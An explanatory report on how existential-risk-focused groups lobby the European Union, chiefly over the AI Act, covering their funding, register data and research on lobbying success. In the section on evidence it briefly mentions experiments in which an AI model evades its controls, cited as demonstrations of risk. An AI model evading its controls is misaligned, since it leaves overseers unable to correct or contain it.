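# How people focused on existential and long-term risk try to influence the European Union, and how well it has worked

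## Which EU decisions are at stake, and who is trying to influence them?

The European Union (EU) makes laws for 27 countries and around 450 million people. Since about 2018, a fairly small number of researchers and advocates who worry mainly about humanity's survival and long-run future have tried to influence its laws, spending and enforcement. Most of their effort has gone into artificial intelligence (AI), above all the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024. Some has gone into biosecurity (protection against natural and man-made epidemics) and the interests of people not yet born.

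An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and reducing existential risk is one of its main causes. The three often overlap, but someone can fear an engineered pandemic purely for the sake of people now alive, and many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals. "Risk-focused groups" is a neutral name for organisations that prioritise existential, catastrophic or long-term risk, whether or not they identify with effective altruism.

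A group has access when a decision-maker hears it, through a meeting, a seat or a submission, and it has influence when its action changes the outcome. An official can meet a group five times and then write what she would have written anyway. Blum (2026), in *Think tanks in Brussels*, a paper for the French government's planning office, concedes that a think tank's influence is hard to measure and suggests that contact with decision-makers may be a more measurable indicator of it. Contact is easier to count, but it is evidence only of access.

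### From draft to enforcement

The AI Act went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, and its course shows where an outsider can get a word in.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing laws. Officials in one department write the draft, which for the AI Act was the department for digital policy. They consult the public, assess the likely effects and clear the draft with other departments, and then the commissioners adopt it as a body. Until it is adopted, other departments and the commissioners' personal political staffs, called cabinets, can change the text. The Commission published its AI Act proposal in April 2021. All later changes are amendments to this draft, so getting an idea into it is valuable, but ideas can still be added afterwards. General-purpose AI, for example, first appeared as a legal concept in a compromise text that the Council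 circulated months after the proposal.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then develop separate positions. In Parliament, a Member called the rapporteur drafts the position and negotiates it. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, because two committees shared the file. "Shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups negotiate compromise wording with them, and any committee member can propose amendments. The full Parliament then votes, as it did on the AI Act in June 2023. In the Council, the country that holds the six-month presidency writes successive compromise texts. National officials debate these in a working party, ambassadors deal with the unresolved points, and ministers approve the result. Approval normally takes 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population, so a few large countries can hold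 up a text. The Council reached its position on the AI Act in December 2022.

The next stage is the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text of a law. The rapporteurs and the Council presidency jointly control the drafting, and Commission officials supply expertise and often propose wording. National governments and political groups can still object through their negotiators. Outsiders cannot attend and usually cannot see the current text unless someone leaks it. The negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, Parliament and the Council approved it in the spring of 2024, and the law entered into force that August.

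Much of what the Act requires in practice was still undecided. The Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as large language models. It adds further duties for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models, including loss of control and help with weapons. The Commission can adjust some details through delegated acts, such as the amount of computing power above which the law presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. The Commission also drafts implementing acts, on which a committee of national representatives votes. European standards bodies write technical standards, with industry engineers doing much of the work. Independent experts drafted the July 2025 Code of Practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose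 models can meet their duties.

National authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces it for general-purpose models. The Act as adopted allowed the Commission to fine providers of these models from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The text is fixed by this stage, but officials still decide what to ask for, whom to investigate and how to interpret vague phrases. The Commission can also propose changes to an existing law, which starts the cycle again. Blum notes that it has pursued regulatory simplification since 2024.

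The EU's seven-year budget needs the agreement of every government and the consent of Parliament. Commission strategies are easier to influence because the Commission writes them alone, but influencing them is less valuable because they aren't binding. Risk-focused groups work on both. The Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes advocacy on a "CERN for AI" (a joint public research institution modelled on Europe's particle-physics laboratory), the European Biotech Act and the EU's strategy for medical countermeasures.

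### The organisations and their funders

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit founded in 2014. It says in its *About us* that it aims to reduce large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies, and that its two priorities in Europe are the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons. It is by far the richest of the groups. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Bundestag's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), lists about €38.5 million in donations in 2025, nearly all from the Lightcone Foundation. That money funds the institute's work everywhere, so it does not show how much the institute spends on the EU. The entry also names three people who lobby for the institute in Germany but puts their combined working time at 0.00 full-time posts and their cost at zero, which is a reason to treat self-declared figures with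 caution.

The Future Society, also American and also founded in 2014, works on AI governance. The fullest public account of its EU work is on LobbyFacts, a site where two groups critical of corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, republish EU register data. As of September 2024, LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* listed four people spending part of their time on EU matters, equal to two full-time posts, and a worldwide budget of €1,990,992 for 2023. Five named donors supplied about 96% of that budget. The largest, DALHAP Investments, gave €750,000. The Future of Life Institute gave €365,000, or 18%, so the two organisations are not wholly independent sources when they ask officials for the same thing.

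The Centre for Future Generations is the only large group that originated in Europe. Technology entrepreneur Steven Schuurman and social entrepreneur Laurens de Groot conceived it in 2021. It began work in Rotterdam in 2022 and set up its headquarters in Brussels in 2023, according to its *Our mission*. It works on AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. In 2025 it spent €7.28 million, of which €5.58 million came from that year's income and the rest from reserves.

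| Organisation | Founded | Brussels presence | Staff | Declared EU lobbying costs | Main funders | Relation to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Active there; head office in California | EU figure not established | No figure required | Lightcone Foundation (2025) | None stated in its German register entry |
| The Future Society | 2014 | EU office registered at its Boston address | 2 full-time equivalents on EU work (4 people) | None declared | DALHAP Investments, Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Future of Life Institute (2023) | None stated in its EU register entry |
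| Centre for Future Generations | 2021–22 | Headquarters since 2023 | 35 full-time equivalents, all programmes (2025) | No figure required | Dreamery Foundation, Tanka Foundation (seed money); Powoki Foundation | None stated; EA-linked through some programme funding |

The last column needs care, because people in Brussels use "effective altruist" loosely, sometimes as an insult. The label is fair only where a document shows a connection through funding, staff or self-description. The Centre for Future Generations has published such a document. *Our funding* lists, among the backers of particular programmes, Giving What We Can USA, an effective-altruist organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. The link is weak, since the Centre's seed money came from elsewhere, chiefly from the foundation of Schuurman, a donor who has also backed pro-climate and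 pro-European political parties.

The evidence linking the Future of Life Institute to a particular ideology is weaker than its reputation might suggest. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico report, connected the institute to Elon Musk and to a "controversial ideology" popular among technology billionaires, but did not name the ideology. That is not enough to give the institute an ideological label. Whether donors of any kind should have this much influence is a separate question, which is still debated.

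Four smaller organisations are also involved. GovAI is a British research group that began at Oxford University in 2018. Pour Demain is a Swiss think tank, and SaferAI is a French non-profit that works on managing the risks of advanced AI. The Talos fellowship prepares people for jobs in European AI policy. The European Policy Centre's *Contributions to projects above 3000 € in 2024* lists €3,114 from Talos Network, less than the French government's representation in Brussels paid. This report does not label any of the four EA-linked, because overlapping interests and acquaintances are not enough to document a link.

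### What the Transparency Register can and cannot show

Most public statistics on EU lobbying come from a single database, the EU Transparency Register. It lists organisations and individuals who try to influence EU policy and the resources they devote to it, and it has a code of conduct and a complaints procedure. By April 2026 it held more than 17,000 organisations, according to *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026), written for the campaign group Transparency International EU. About 700 of the entries are think tanks, by Blum's count, and around a hundred of those are based in Brussels.

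The agreement between the three institutions that has governed the EU Transparency Register since July 2021 calls it "mandatory", according to the register's *Guidelines*, but critics call it voluntary. No law obliges lobbyists to register, but the institutions require registration for certain things lobbyists want, such as a meeting with a commissioner. Sanctions are weak, and lobbyists supply all the data themselves except the data on Parliament access badges and Commission meetings, according to Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a training presentation for journalists.

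Those meetings are therefore the strongest evidence of access in the register. LobbyFacts lists seven for The Future Society, though two look like the same conversation entered twice. Of the remaining six, one concerned strategic foresight and five the AI Act. Four of those five were with the same official, Werner Stengg, a cabinet member who worked on digital policy. Three of the five took place in October and November 2023, in the last weeks before the trilogue deal. A group with two full-time posts thus had impressive access to people close to the negotiation while the wording was still changing. The listing doesn't show what the officials did with what they heard. It also leaves out meetings with lower-ranking staff, who do most of the drafting. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission has since widened its disclosure from about 400 senior officials to about 1,500, so later years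 should be better documented.

Money is harder to compare. The technology industry declares about €151 million a year for EU lobbying, a figure that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated from the register in October 2025. It covers 733 companies and associations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation* (2025). The total was €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Meta alone declares €10 million, according to Kroet's Euronews article *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). That is more than the combined total budgets of the Centre for Future Generations and The Future Society. Pisonero Hernández's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (2026) gives a lower figure of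 €73 million for 2026, taken from LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026). That figure counts only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each, so it does not mean that the industry has cut back.

No comparable figure exists for non-commercial organisations, which have not had to declare a lobbying budget since September 2021. They report their total budget instead, and for most of them EU lobbying is a small part of it. In Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, Transparency International EU calls it "factually misleading" to compare commercial and non-commercial organisations side by side.

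The latest available total budgets for the Centre for Future Generations (2025) and The Future Society (2023) come to €9.3 million. The industry's €151 million is about 16 times as much. Adding the Future of Life Institute's worldwide donations lowers the ratio to about 3 to 1, because most of that money belongs to a large American budget. Both ratios compare the industry's lobbying spending with the groups' total budgets. For the first two groups alone, the gap in lobbying spending must be wider than 16 to 1, since their budgets also pay for such things as climate research and work outside Europe. Counting every other risk-focused group would narrow the gap. The €151 million also covers all digital files, including competition and online platforms, where risk-focused groups hardly compete. According to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*,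 the industry has 890 full-time lobbyists, 437 of them with badges for Parliament, while The Future Society has two full-time posts and no badges.

Even with every caveat, the industry spends far more on lobbying, but that does not mean it wins in the same proportion. Some of the money goes on companies lobbying against each other, and according to NEWS.am's summary of the Politico report, Google and Microsoft lost arguments to the Future of Life Institute over the AI Act. Risk-focused groups are also not poor by think-tank standards. Blum ranks MCC Brussels, a Eurosceptic institute with close ties to Hungary's former government, as the third best-funded think tank in Brussels, on €6 million a year. The Centre for Future Generations had slightly less income than that in 2025 and spent more.

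### Was the EU worth the effort?

Effective altruists debated whether trying to influence the EU was worthwhile before there was much of a track record to judge by. The debate was most active around the start of 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft and participants estimated that the movement had the equivalent of about five people working full-time on EU AI policy. The debate was partly about careers and grants.

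The main argument for trying to influence the EU was the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond EU borders. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules worldwide because running two versions of a product costs more than complying everywhere, and de jure when foreign governments copy the law. The usual example was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, whose protections Microsoft extended to users outside Europe. Supporters also argued that the EU was about to fix legal meanings for words such as "robustness" and "general purpose", which might last 15 to 30 years because the EU rarely rewrites its laws.

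Sceptics replied that the leading AI developers were outside the EU. Of 74 known projects aiming at artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks), only ten were in the EU. The EU also had very little military research, so it would have little influence over a system developed by a defence programme. If artificial general intelligence was less than five years away, a law that took three years to pass and longer to apply would arrive too late. Some sceptics also feared that European rules might do harm by slowing American firms more than Chinese ones, or by turning AI safety into a partisan issue.

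The absence of developers is a weaker objection than it first looks. EU product law binds whoever sells in the EU, wherever the engineers sit, and a region with few AI champions of its own has less to lose by regulating. What the objection needs is a reason for developers to give up European customers. *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to supply one. Drawing on Bradford, it set out five conditions for the de facto Brussels effect:

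- the EU wants to regulate the field;
- its market is too large for companies to forgo;
- its institutions have the capacity and the mandate to regulate;
- the companies and people affected cannot easily move out of reach;
- companies cannot cheaply split their product into an EU version and another for everyone else.

The post argued that all five hold if AI improves gradually and private companies sell each improvement, but that three fail if progress is sudden and a few companies and governments race for a winner-takes-all prize. In that race, the prize would be worth more than the European market, member states would block rules that conflict with their national interests, and developers slowed down by the rules would either relocate or lose to rivals that had relocated.

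This usefully shifted the disagreement from the EU's merits to the pace and form of AI progress. But the post links developments that need not occur together. Progress could be very fast while private companies still depend on sales to Europeans to fund it, in which case the market-size condition would still hold. The author granted in the discussion that a fuller analysis would separate these dynamics and test the combinations. Whether to focus on the EU was still unsettled when Aird gathered the relevant posts into *Should you focus on the EU if you're interested in AI governance*, a reading list last edited in January 2023.

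One participant who was working on the AI Act at the time thought a different failure was more likely than any of these. The law might pass, and even spread abroad, but require almost nothing of anyone, much as EU privacy rules had filled the internet with cookie banners that people dismiss without reading. He recalled that the privacy regulation had also started with good ideas, such as a strong right to an explanation of automated decisions, but negotiators had bargained them out.

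## What does research on EU lobbying show about who gets their way?

Even if the EU was the right place to work, a handful of people might not have been able to change anything there. Political scientists have compared what lobbyists wanted with what they got across a few hundred disputed EU decisions. None of their studies looks at risk-focused groups separately, but they give some idea of which groups tend to get their way, and when. The findings differ a good deal, partly because the studies measure different things.

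### Three ways to measure success

Influence is hard to measure because researchers can't rerun a negotiation without a particular lobbyist. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, sorted their attempts into three methods: comparing the outcome with what each group wanted, asking participants who had influence, and tracing a decision step by step.

The first method yields a measure called preference attainment, meaning how close the final decision lies to what a group asked for. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose a new law will oblige companies to test a product, and a scale from 0 to 100 shows how strict the duty is. The existing rule stands at 10. The Commission proposes 40, a small think tank asks for 80, and the final law lands at 60. On the simplest calculation, the think tank ended up 20 points short. A better calculation also takes into account where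 things would have stood with no new law, which here means the existing rule:

success = |demand − existing rule| − |demand − final law| = |80 − 10| − |80 − 60| = 70 − 20 = 50

The think tank gained 50 of a possible 70 points, and it could truthfully tell its donors that the law went 20 points further than the Commission had proposed.

Now suppose that Parliament already wanted 80 before the think tank began lobbying, that the Council accepted the Commission's 40, and that the two split the difference. The law would have ended up at 60 without the think tank, so its attainment is still 50 but its influence is zero. If its arguments had instead moved Parliament from 60 to 80, the law would have ended up at 50 without them, and the think tank could claim credit for 10 of its 50 points.

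The score can also understate a group's influence. An industry association that wanted to keep the rule at 10 scores −50, even if its lobbying lowered the result by 20 points from the 80 that ministers would otherwise have accepted. The score also doesn't depend on how ambitious a group was, since a group that demanded 60, 80 or 100 would have scored the same 50.

As Dür points out, preference attainment can pick up influence that leaves no visible trace, such as a private conversation or officials' fear that companies will invest elsewhere, and researchers can apply it to many decisions at once. But it depends on knowing what groups really wanted, and their stated positions may be bargaining positions. It can also understate the influence of a group that loses on most points but wins the one it cares about.

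Researchers can ask participants who had influence, which gives a measure called attributed influence. This method is cheap, and respondents can take every channel into account, including public campaigns. But it measures reputation. Lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür reports that on EU trade policy, non-governmental organisations complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of non-governmental organisations. Outside experts are not much more reliable, since they may just repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful.

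The third method, process-tracing, follows the steps from a group's demand to a meeting, the official's response and finally the wording of the law. Of the three methods, only this one can show how influence worked. Dür's main example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists. She argued that the group helped bring about the Single European Act, which led to the single market, citing its access to leaders, the timing of its activities and the reappearance of its ideas in decisions.

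The records usually have gaps, however, and researchers can easily mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of influence. Interviewees misremember, lobbyists claim credit, and officials deny that anyone swayed them. Researchers also don't agree on what counts as influential. Dür describes a case in which an oil companies' forum fought off a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The researcher who studied the case still judged the forum not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions.

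Dür concludes that process-tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, so researchers should combine them where they can. A single law such as the AI Act involves too few decisions for statistical analysis, so researchers have to rely mostly on process-tracing. The large studies still show what usually happens.

### When business loses

The best-known finding of these studies is that business does worse than its critics assume. In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) applied the formula above to 70 laws the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. They drew a random sample and kept mostly proposals that at least two of five newspapers had mentioned. They then held 95 interviews, averaging 70 minutes, with Commission officials who had handled the proposals.

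The officials named up to three disputed issues in each proposal. For each issue, they placed the positions of the prominent lobby groups and the EU institutions on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the final outcome and the fallback, which is what would have applied if the talks had failed. This produced 112 issues and 1,043 lobbying positions, 651 of them held by business.

One issue was tyre noise. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted no change (0), and environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres (100). The final limits ran from 70 to 74 decibels depending on the tyre's width, and the official placed this outcome at 75 on the scale. The environmental groups therefore gained 75 points and the manufacturers lost 75.

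The obvious weakness is that the findings depend heavily on the memory of officials from one institution. The researchers checked 251 of the positions against what the groups had written in public consultations, and agreement was high (0.87 on a measure where 1 is perfect). They did not do a similar check on where officials had placed the final laws. They defined a citizen group as one whose cause is not tied to its members' jobs. In a later summary, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall reported that 65% of citizen groups won and 12% lost, while 39% of business actors won and 44% lost. In reply to a reader, Marshall added that they had reclassified a few apparent citizen groups whose members turned out to be largely big companies, which in two cases the policymakers had not known.

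Citizen groups scored 25 on average, and business scored −2. A gap of about 20 points remained after the researchers accounted for differences in technical knowledge, media attention, distance from the Commission's position and several other factors.

Their explanation starts with the Commission, which gains standing by proposing laws. Because the single market is largely built, most of the laws it can still propose are regulations to protect consumers, workers or the environment. Citizen groups usually want such rules and Parliament tends to agree, while business defends the status quo. Most proposals eventually pass, so business can often only limit its losses.

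The advantage depended on how far apart the groups' positions were and on whether Parliament decided jointly with the Council or had a lesser role, usually just giving an opinion.

| Average success score | All issues | High conflict | Low conflict | Parliament decides jointly | Parliament has a lesser role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | −1.8 | −8.7 | 9.6 | −2.6 | 23.6 |
| Citizen groups | 25.2 | 28.1 | 15.8 | 30.8 | 14.1 |

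In the raw averages, business did better than citizen groups when Parliament was weak, and still did worse, but by less, when conflict was low. With controls for other factors, the two did about equally well in both situations, so it is safer to conclude that these conditions remove citizen groups' advantage than that they give business one.

The result also depends on the formula. On the typical issue, the fallback was at 0, business at 27, the outcome at 50 and citizen groups at 100. Business was 23 points from the outcome and citizen groups were 50 points away, so business would have won if success were measured simply by distance from the outcome. Dür and colleagues had good reason to measure from the fallback, since a group that prevents something worse has achieved something. But 36% of business actors wanted the fallback, so they could never score above zero. The findings held when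 the researchers dropped all groups in that position. Even so, much of the score reflects the tendency of EU laws to pass, which puts the people who wanted them ahead.

Dür and colleagues warn that success does not imply influence, since the institutions might have bargained their way to the same laws with no lobbying at all. They argue that luck would not favour one type of group so consistently. That rules out luck, but citizen groups could still succeed because Parliament and the Commission already agree with them, as in the invented example. Agreement is probably not the whole story, because the gap in success hardly changed when they controlled for each group's distance from the majorities in the Council and Parliament. But this still doesn't show what would have happened if the groups had not lobbied.

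The study starts from the Commission's proposal, so it also can't count ideas that business blocked earlier. It leaves out groups that lobbied largely unnoticed, because officials named only prominent ones. A later book by Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, makes the more cautious claim that business is no more influential than other interests.

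### Money, allies and attention

Other researchers think the type of group matters less than the circumstances and what the group has to offer. Mahoney (2007), in *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union*, explained success by the political institutions, the issue, and the group and its strategy. For the EU, she asked a random sample of lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently. This gave her 26 issues, and for each she recorded whether the outcome matched what the groups wanted. According to Dür and colleagues, a later study by Mahoney and one by Heike Klüver both found that group type made no difference.

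Klüver's main point in *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) is that researchers should look at whole camps. Across 56 issues and 2,696 groups, she found that success depended on the combined information, citizen support and economic power of everyone on the same side. If she is right, a tiny organisation in a strong camp can share in a victory it contributed almost nothing to, and a rich one in a weak camp can lose. Her method is limited because she covered only groups that had answered online consultations and relied on the Commission's initial proposal to measure influence (LSE's *Book Review*, 2013).

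Dür and colleagues found no benefit from having more groups on one's side, and a slight disadvantage in some of their calculations. That may be because they counted allies, whereas Klüver added up what those allies brought. Working together may also matter more than agreeing. *Co-operation as currency*, based on a survey about 50 policy issues in five European countries, reports that participants saw groups that actively co-operated as more influential, and that co-operation changed how much a group's own money mattered. These findings are about lobbying in those countries, so they are only suggestive for Brussels.

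On money itself, the most striking numbers come from Stevens and De Bruycker (2020), in *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media*. They surveyed 183 lobbyists about 41 EU issues and counted a group as influential only if it named itself and at least one other participant named it too. They then estimated the chance of being influential for groups of different sizes:

- on issues that the media ignored, 3% for a group with one member of staff and 70% for a group with 50;
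- on issues with heavy media coverage, 25% for a group with one member of staff and 7% for a group with 50.

Their explanation is that on issues that get little news coverage, policymakers mainly need technical information, which is expensive to produce. Once an issue is in the news, they care more about what the public thinks, and a good slogan or a grassroots campaign can help a lobby group more than a large staff. On the much-publicised proposal to tax financial transactions, a debt-campaigning network with five staff had a significant impact, while a savings banks' association with more than 30 did not.

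This could still be consistent with the finding by Dür and colleagues that media attention had no relation to success, because they looked for an average effect across all groups. If attention helps small groups and hurts large ones, the average could easily be close to zero.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern, because they are estimates from a statistical model and a group with 50 staff is unusually large. A second analysis of the same survey, *The people versus the money* (2024), instead measured influence as the share of respondents on an issue who named a group as influential. Across all issues, the predicted share rose only from 10% for a group with one Brussels employee to 25% for a group with 50, and media attention made no significant difference to a group's reputation for influence.

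That analysis also tested whether public support mattered, by comparing each group's position with EU-wide opinion polls. Public support on its own did not make a group more influential. More staff helped only if at least half the public agreed with the group, and public agreement helped only groups with more than about 20 staff. Small groups with popular causes seem to lack the means to make policymakers notice that support. Because the two analyses use the same data, they don't independently confirm that staff numbers matter.

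Public support matters more when the Commission is choosing what to work on, according to *Information, politicization, and reputation* (Stevens and Willems, 2024). The study covered 158 groups with direct access to the Commission on 65 issues connected with the European Green Deal, the EU's climate and environment programme. Groups that emphasised how many people backed them were better at getting issues onto the Commission's agenda, or keeping them off it, than groups that emphasised expertise. Stevens and Willems think this is because the Commission wants to be seen as responding to the public when it sets priorities. Neither approach did systematically better on issues that attracted little attention and few lobbyists.

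*Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* (Stevens 2025) uses many of the same interviews to compare types of group on 56 issues. It measures influence by whether groups got the agenda they wanted and by whether they considered themselves influential. Citizen groups did better than business, but only when they attracted media attention. The balance may shift once the Commission has decided to act. *Lobbying Across Policy Stages* (Stevens 2024) argues that political pressure works best when the Commission sets its priorities and expertise works best when it drafts the policy.

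### What officials want in return for access

*A Comparative Study of Business Lobbying in the European Parliament* (Bouwen, 2002) proposes that lobbying is an exchange, which would help explain these findings. In this theory, officials need information that they can't produce themselves, and they give access to whoever can supply it. Bouwen interviewed lobbyists, officials and politicians in EU financial services, using 63 interviews to develop the theory and another 63 to test it.

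Bouwen calls this information "access goods" and distinguishes three kinds. The first is expert knowledge, the technical know-how needed to write a workable law. Barclays, for example, can explain how capital rules affect commercial banks. The other two are information about what an industry wants across Europe, which the European Banking Federation can provide for banks, and about what it wants in one country, which the Belgian Bankers Association can provide for Belgium. Large companies are good at supplying expertise, and can do so quickly because their managers can decide on their own. Associations know less about the technical details and are slower because their members have to agree first, but they can speak for a whole industry.

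The EU institutions want different things from lobbyists. The Commission drafts complicated laws with limited staff, so it mainly needs expertise. Members of Parliament want to be re-elected, and Dür and colleagues argue that this makes them value a group's claim to speak for ordinary people.

Bouwen measured access rather than influence, but he considered access necessary for influencing EU legislation. That claim seems a little too strong, since a newspaper campaign can change a politician's mind without anyone from the campaign meeting her.

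### Prospects for a small group of experts

Bouwen's theory predicts that a risk-focused group with a few Brussels staff, technical knowledge, secure funding and almost no members will get meetings, above all with Commission officials drafting or negotiating a complicated law. The Future Society's repeated meetings with one cabinet member fit this well. However, the expertise Bouwen had in mind comes from running a business. A think tank can explain a risk or find a gap in a legal definition, but it usually can't tell officials what compliance would cost or how a company's unreleased product works. It will be most useful where officials need advice from someone other than the companies concerned.

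Such a group should do worse when the Commission is deciding what to work on, because it has no supporters to point to. Favourable opinion polls may not help much either, if public agreement benefits only groups with more than about 20 staff. Dür and colleagues put think tanks in a category of "other actors" that also included trade unions and government bodies. This category scored about 13 points below citizen groups after controls, which is only weak evidence about think tanks. Working with larger membership organisations would be a sensible remedy, though it would make it harder to tell afterwards who had changed the law.

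Secure funding helps a group hire experts, but on issues that get little media attention, the advantage comes from having more staff than most groups, and the technology industry has far more. Media attention should reduce that advantage. But the 25% that Stevens and De Bruycker estimated for one-person groups on prominent issues is probably too optimistic for a think tank, because the small groups they had in mind could mobilise the public.

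The stage of the process should also matter a great deal. When Parliament and the Council negotiated the AI Act, Parliament had full powers and lobby groups were in open conflict. Supporters of regulation usually score well under those conditions, so a risk-focused group that wanted strict rules would probably have had a good attainment score even if its lobbying had no effect. Business should do better when technical standards and delegated acts are written, because that stage involves less publicity and a weaker Parliament. However, none of these studies measured success at that stage, and a small group might do unusually well if its own experts were invited to help with the drafting.

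This all assumes the Commission wants more regulation. Stevens thinks business may regain the upper hand now that simplification is a priority. In the invented example, the law now stands at 60. Suppose the Commission proposes cutting it to 30 and the negotiators settle on 45. The think tank, which still wants 80, scores 20 − 35 = −15. But if the law would have fallen to 30 without its lobbying, the think tank had 15 points of influence despite losing, compared with none in its earlier victory.

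## What kinds of evidence move EU officials?

A think tank that gets a meeting still has to bring evidence the official can use. The Commission's rules describe what that evidence should be, but they only govern how officials justify a proposal, and people often choose a policy first and collect the evidence afterwards. It is much harder to find cases where a particular report, forecast or accident changed a decision.

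### Costs, benefits and catastrophes

Before the Commission proposes a law with significant economic, social or environmental effects, its officials normally have to write an impact assessment. They define the problem, explain why the EU rather than the member states should deal with it, set out several options and estimate the costs and benefits of each. Under the Commission's guidelines, they should quantify the effects where possible and otherwise describe them in words.

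The draft then goes to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a panel of Commission officials and outside experts who work independently of the department that wrote it. If the Board gives a negative opinion, the department normally has to revise the assessment and resubmit it. The Board gave the first version of the AI Act's assessment a negative opinion in December 2020 and a revised version a positive one in March 2021. The assessment estimated that meeting the new requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth around €170,000. Officials can directly use a better estimate of a cost like that.

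Nobody can produce a figure of that kind for a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose that a safety rule for advanced AI would cost companies €1 billion in total, that the catastrophe would cost €10 trillion, and that the rule would make it a tenth less likely. The expected benefit is then:

probability of catastrophe × 1/10 × €10 trillion = probability × €1 trillion

| Probability without the rule | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
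|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | €10 billion | +€9 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | €1 billion | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | €0.1 billion | −€0.9 billion |

Whether the rule is worth having depends on the probability, and AI experts' estimates of it differ by more than a factor of a hundred. The assumption that the rule removes a tenth of the risk is also a guess. A department could get whichever answer it wanted by picking the right number, so the Board would have good reason to object.

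Including human extinction makes the calculation even less useful. If the loss were a thousand times larger, the rule would break even at a probability of one in a million, but so would almost any rule that might help a little, including some very bad ones. But the Commission's guidance also recommends discounting future effects by 3% a year, so a loss a century from now counts for about 5% of the same loss today, and most of the future that longtermists care about counts for almost nothing.

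Under the precautionary principle, EU law lets authorities act before the science is settled. In 2002 the court now known as the General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not established how much harm it did to people. But the court also held that authorities can't act on a purely hypothetical risk. Demonstrations are therefore valuable to risk-focused groups. An experiment in which an AI model evades its controls makes the risk less hypothetical, even if nobody can use it to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

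The Board examines only what the Commission submits. Parliament and the Council have agreed to assess their own substantial amendments when they think it appropriate, but rarely do. The rules on general-purpose AI entered the AI Act as amendments, so nobody had to convince the Board that their benefits outweighed their costs. A group whose main argument is hard to quantify should therefore find it easier to add something to a law under negotiation than to get it into the Commission's draft.

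### Expertise and pressure

Lobbying researchers distinguish expert information, about whether a policy would work and what it would cost, from political information, about what voters want or consider fair. For *Pressure and expertise*, De Bruycker (2016) interviewed 143 lobbyists who had worked on 78 Commission proposals from 2008 to 2010. The lobbyists mostly gave civil servants expert information and kept political information for political officials and public campaigns. According to Bernhagen, Duer and Marshall, the Commission has reason to want good information because it tries to write proposals that Parliament and the Council will pass.

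These interviews show what lobbyists supply, but lobbyists could be wrong about what works. *Speaking for the People?* (Flöthe 2019) tested this on national policy in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, not on the EU institutions. Of the 1,410 organisations and experts surveyed, 380 answered the relevant questions. They rated how often they had used each type of argument on a particular issue (from 1 to 5) and how much impact they had had (from 1 to 11). With other factors held constant, each extra point for expert information was associated with about one more point of self-rated impact, while each extra point for information on public preferences was associated with 0.4 points less.

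Since the lobbyists were rating themselves, Flöthe also checked whether the outcome matched what they had wanted. The predicted chance of success was 40% for those who relied mainly on public preferences and 73% for those who relied mainly on expertise. This difference only appeared after Flöthe allowed for factors such as money and allies. Flöthe suspects that weak groups talk about public opinion because they have little expertise to offer, in which case those arguments aren't what holds them back. Expertise helped no more on regulatory issues than on others, which is odd if officials value it because the subject is technical. Groups in the category that included think tanks rated their own impact about 0.7 points lower than citizen groups rated theirs, even when both used the same mix of arguments.

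Public pressure works in the EU under certain conditions. In *Lobbying strategies and success*, De Bruycker and Beyers (2018) drew on media coverage and more than 200 interviews about 78 proposals. They found that appeals to the public led to success when a lobbyist's position had popular support in the media debate and when the lobbyist worked in a coalition. De Bruycker also analysed 125 EU legislative cases and concluded that media attention helps lobbyists only if they manage to present their position as in the public interest. Risk-focused groups should find this easy, because preventing a catastrophe is plainly in the public interest, but it is harder for them to convince the public that the catastrophe might happen.

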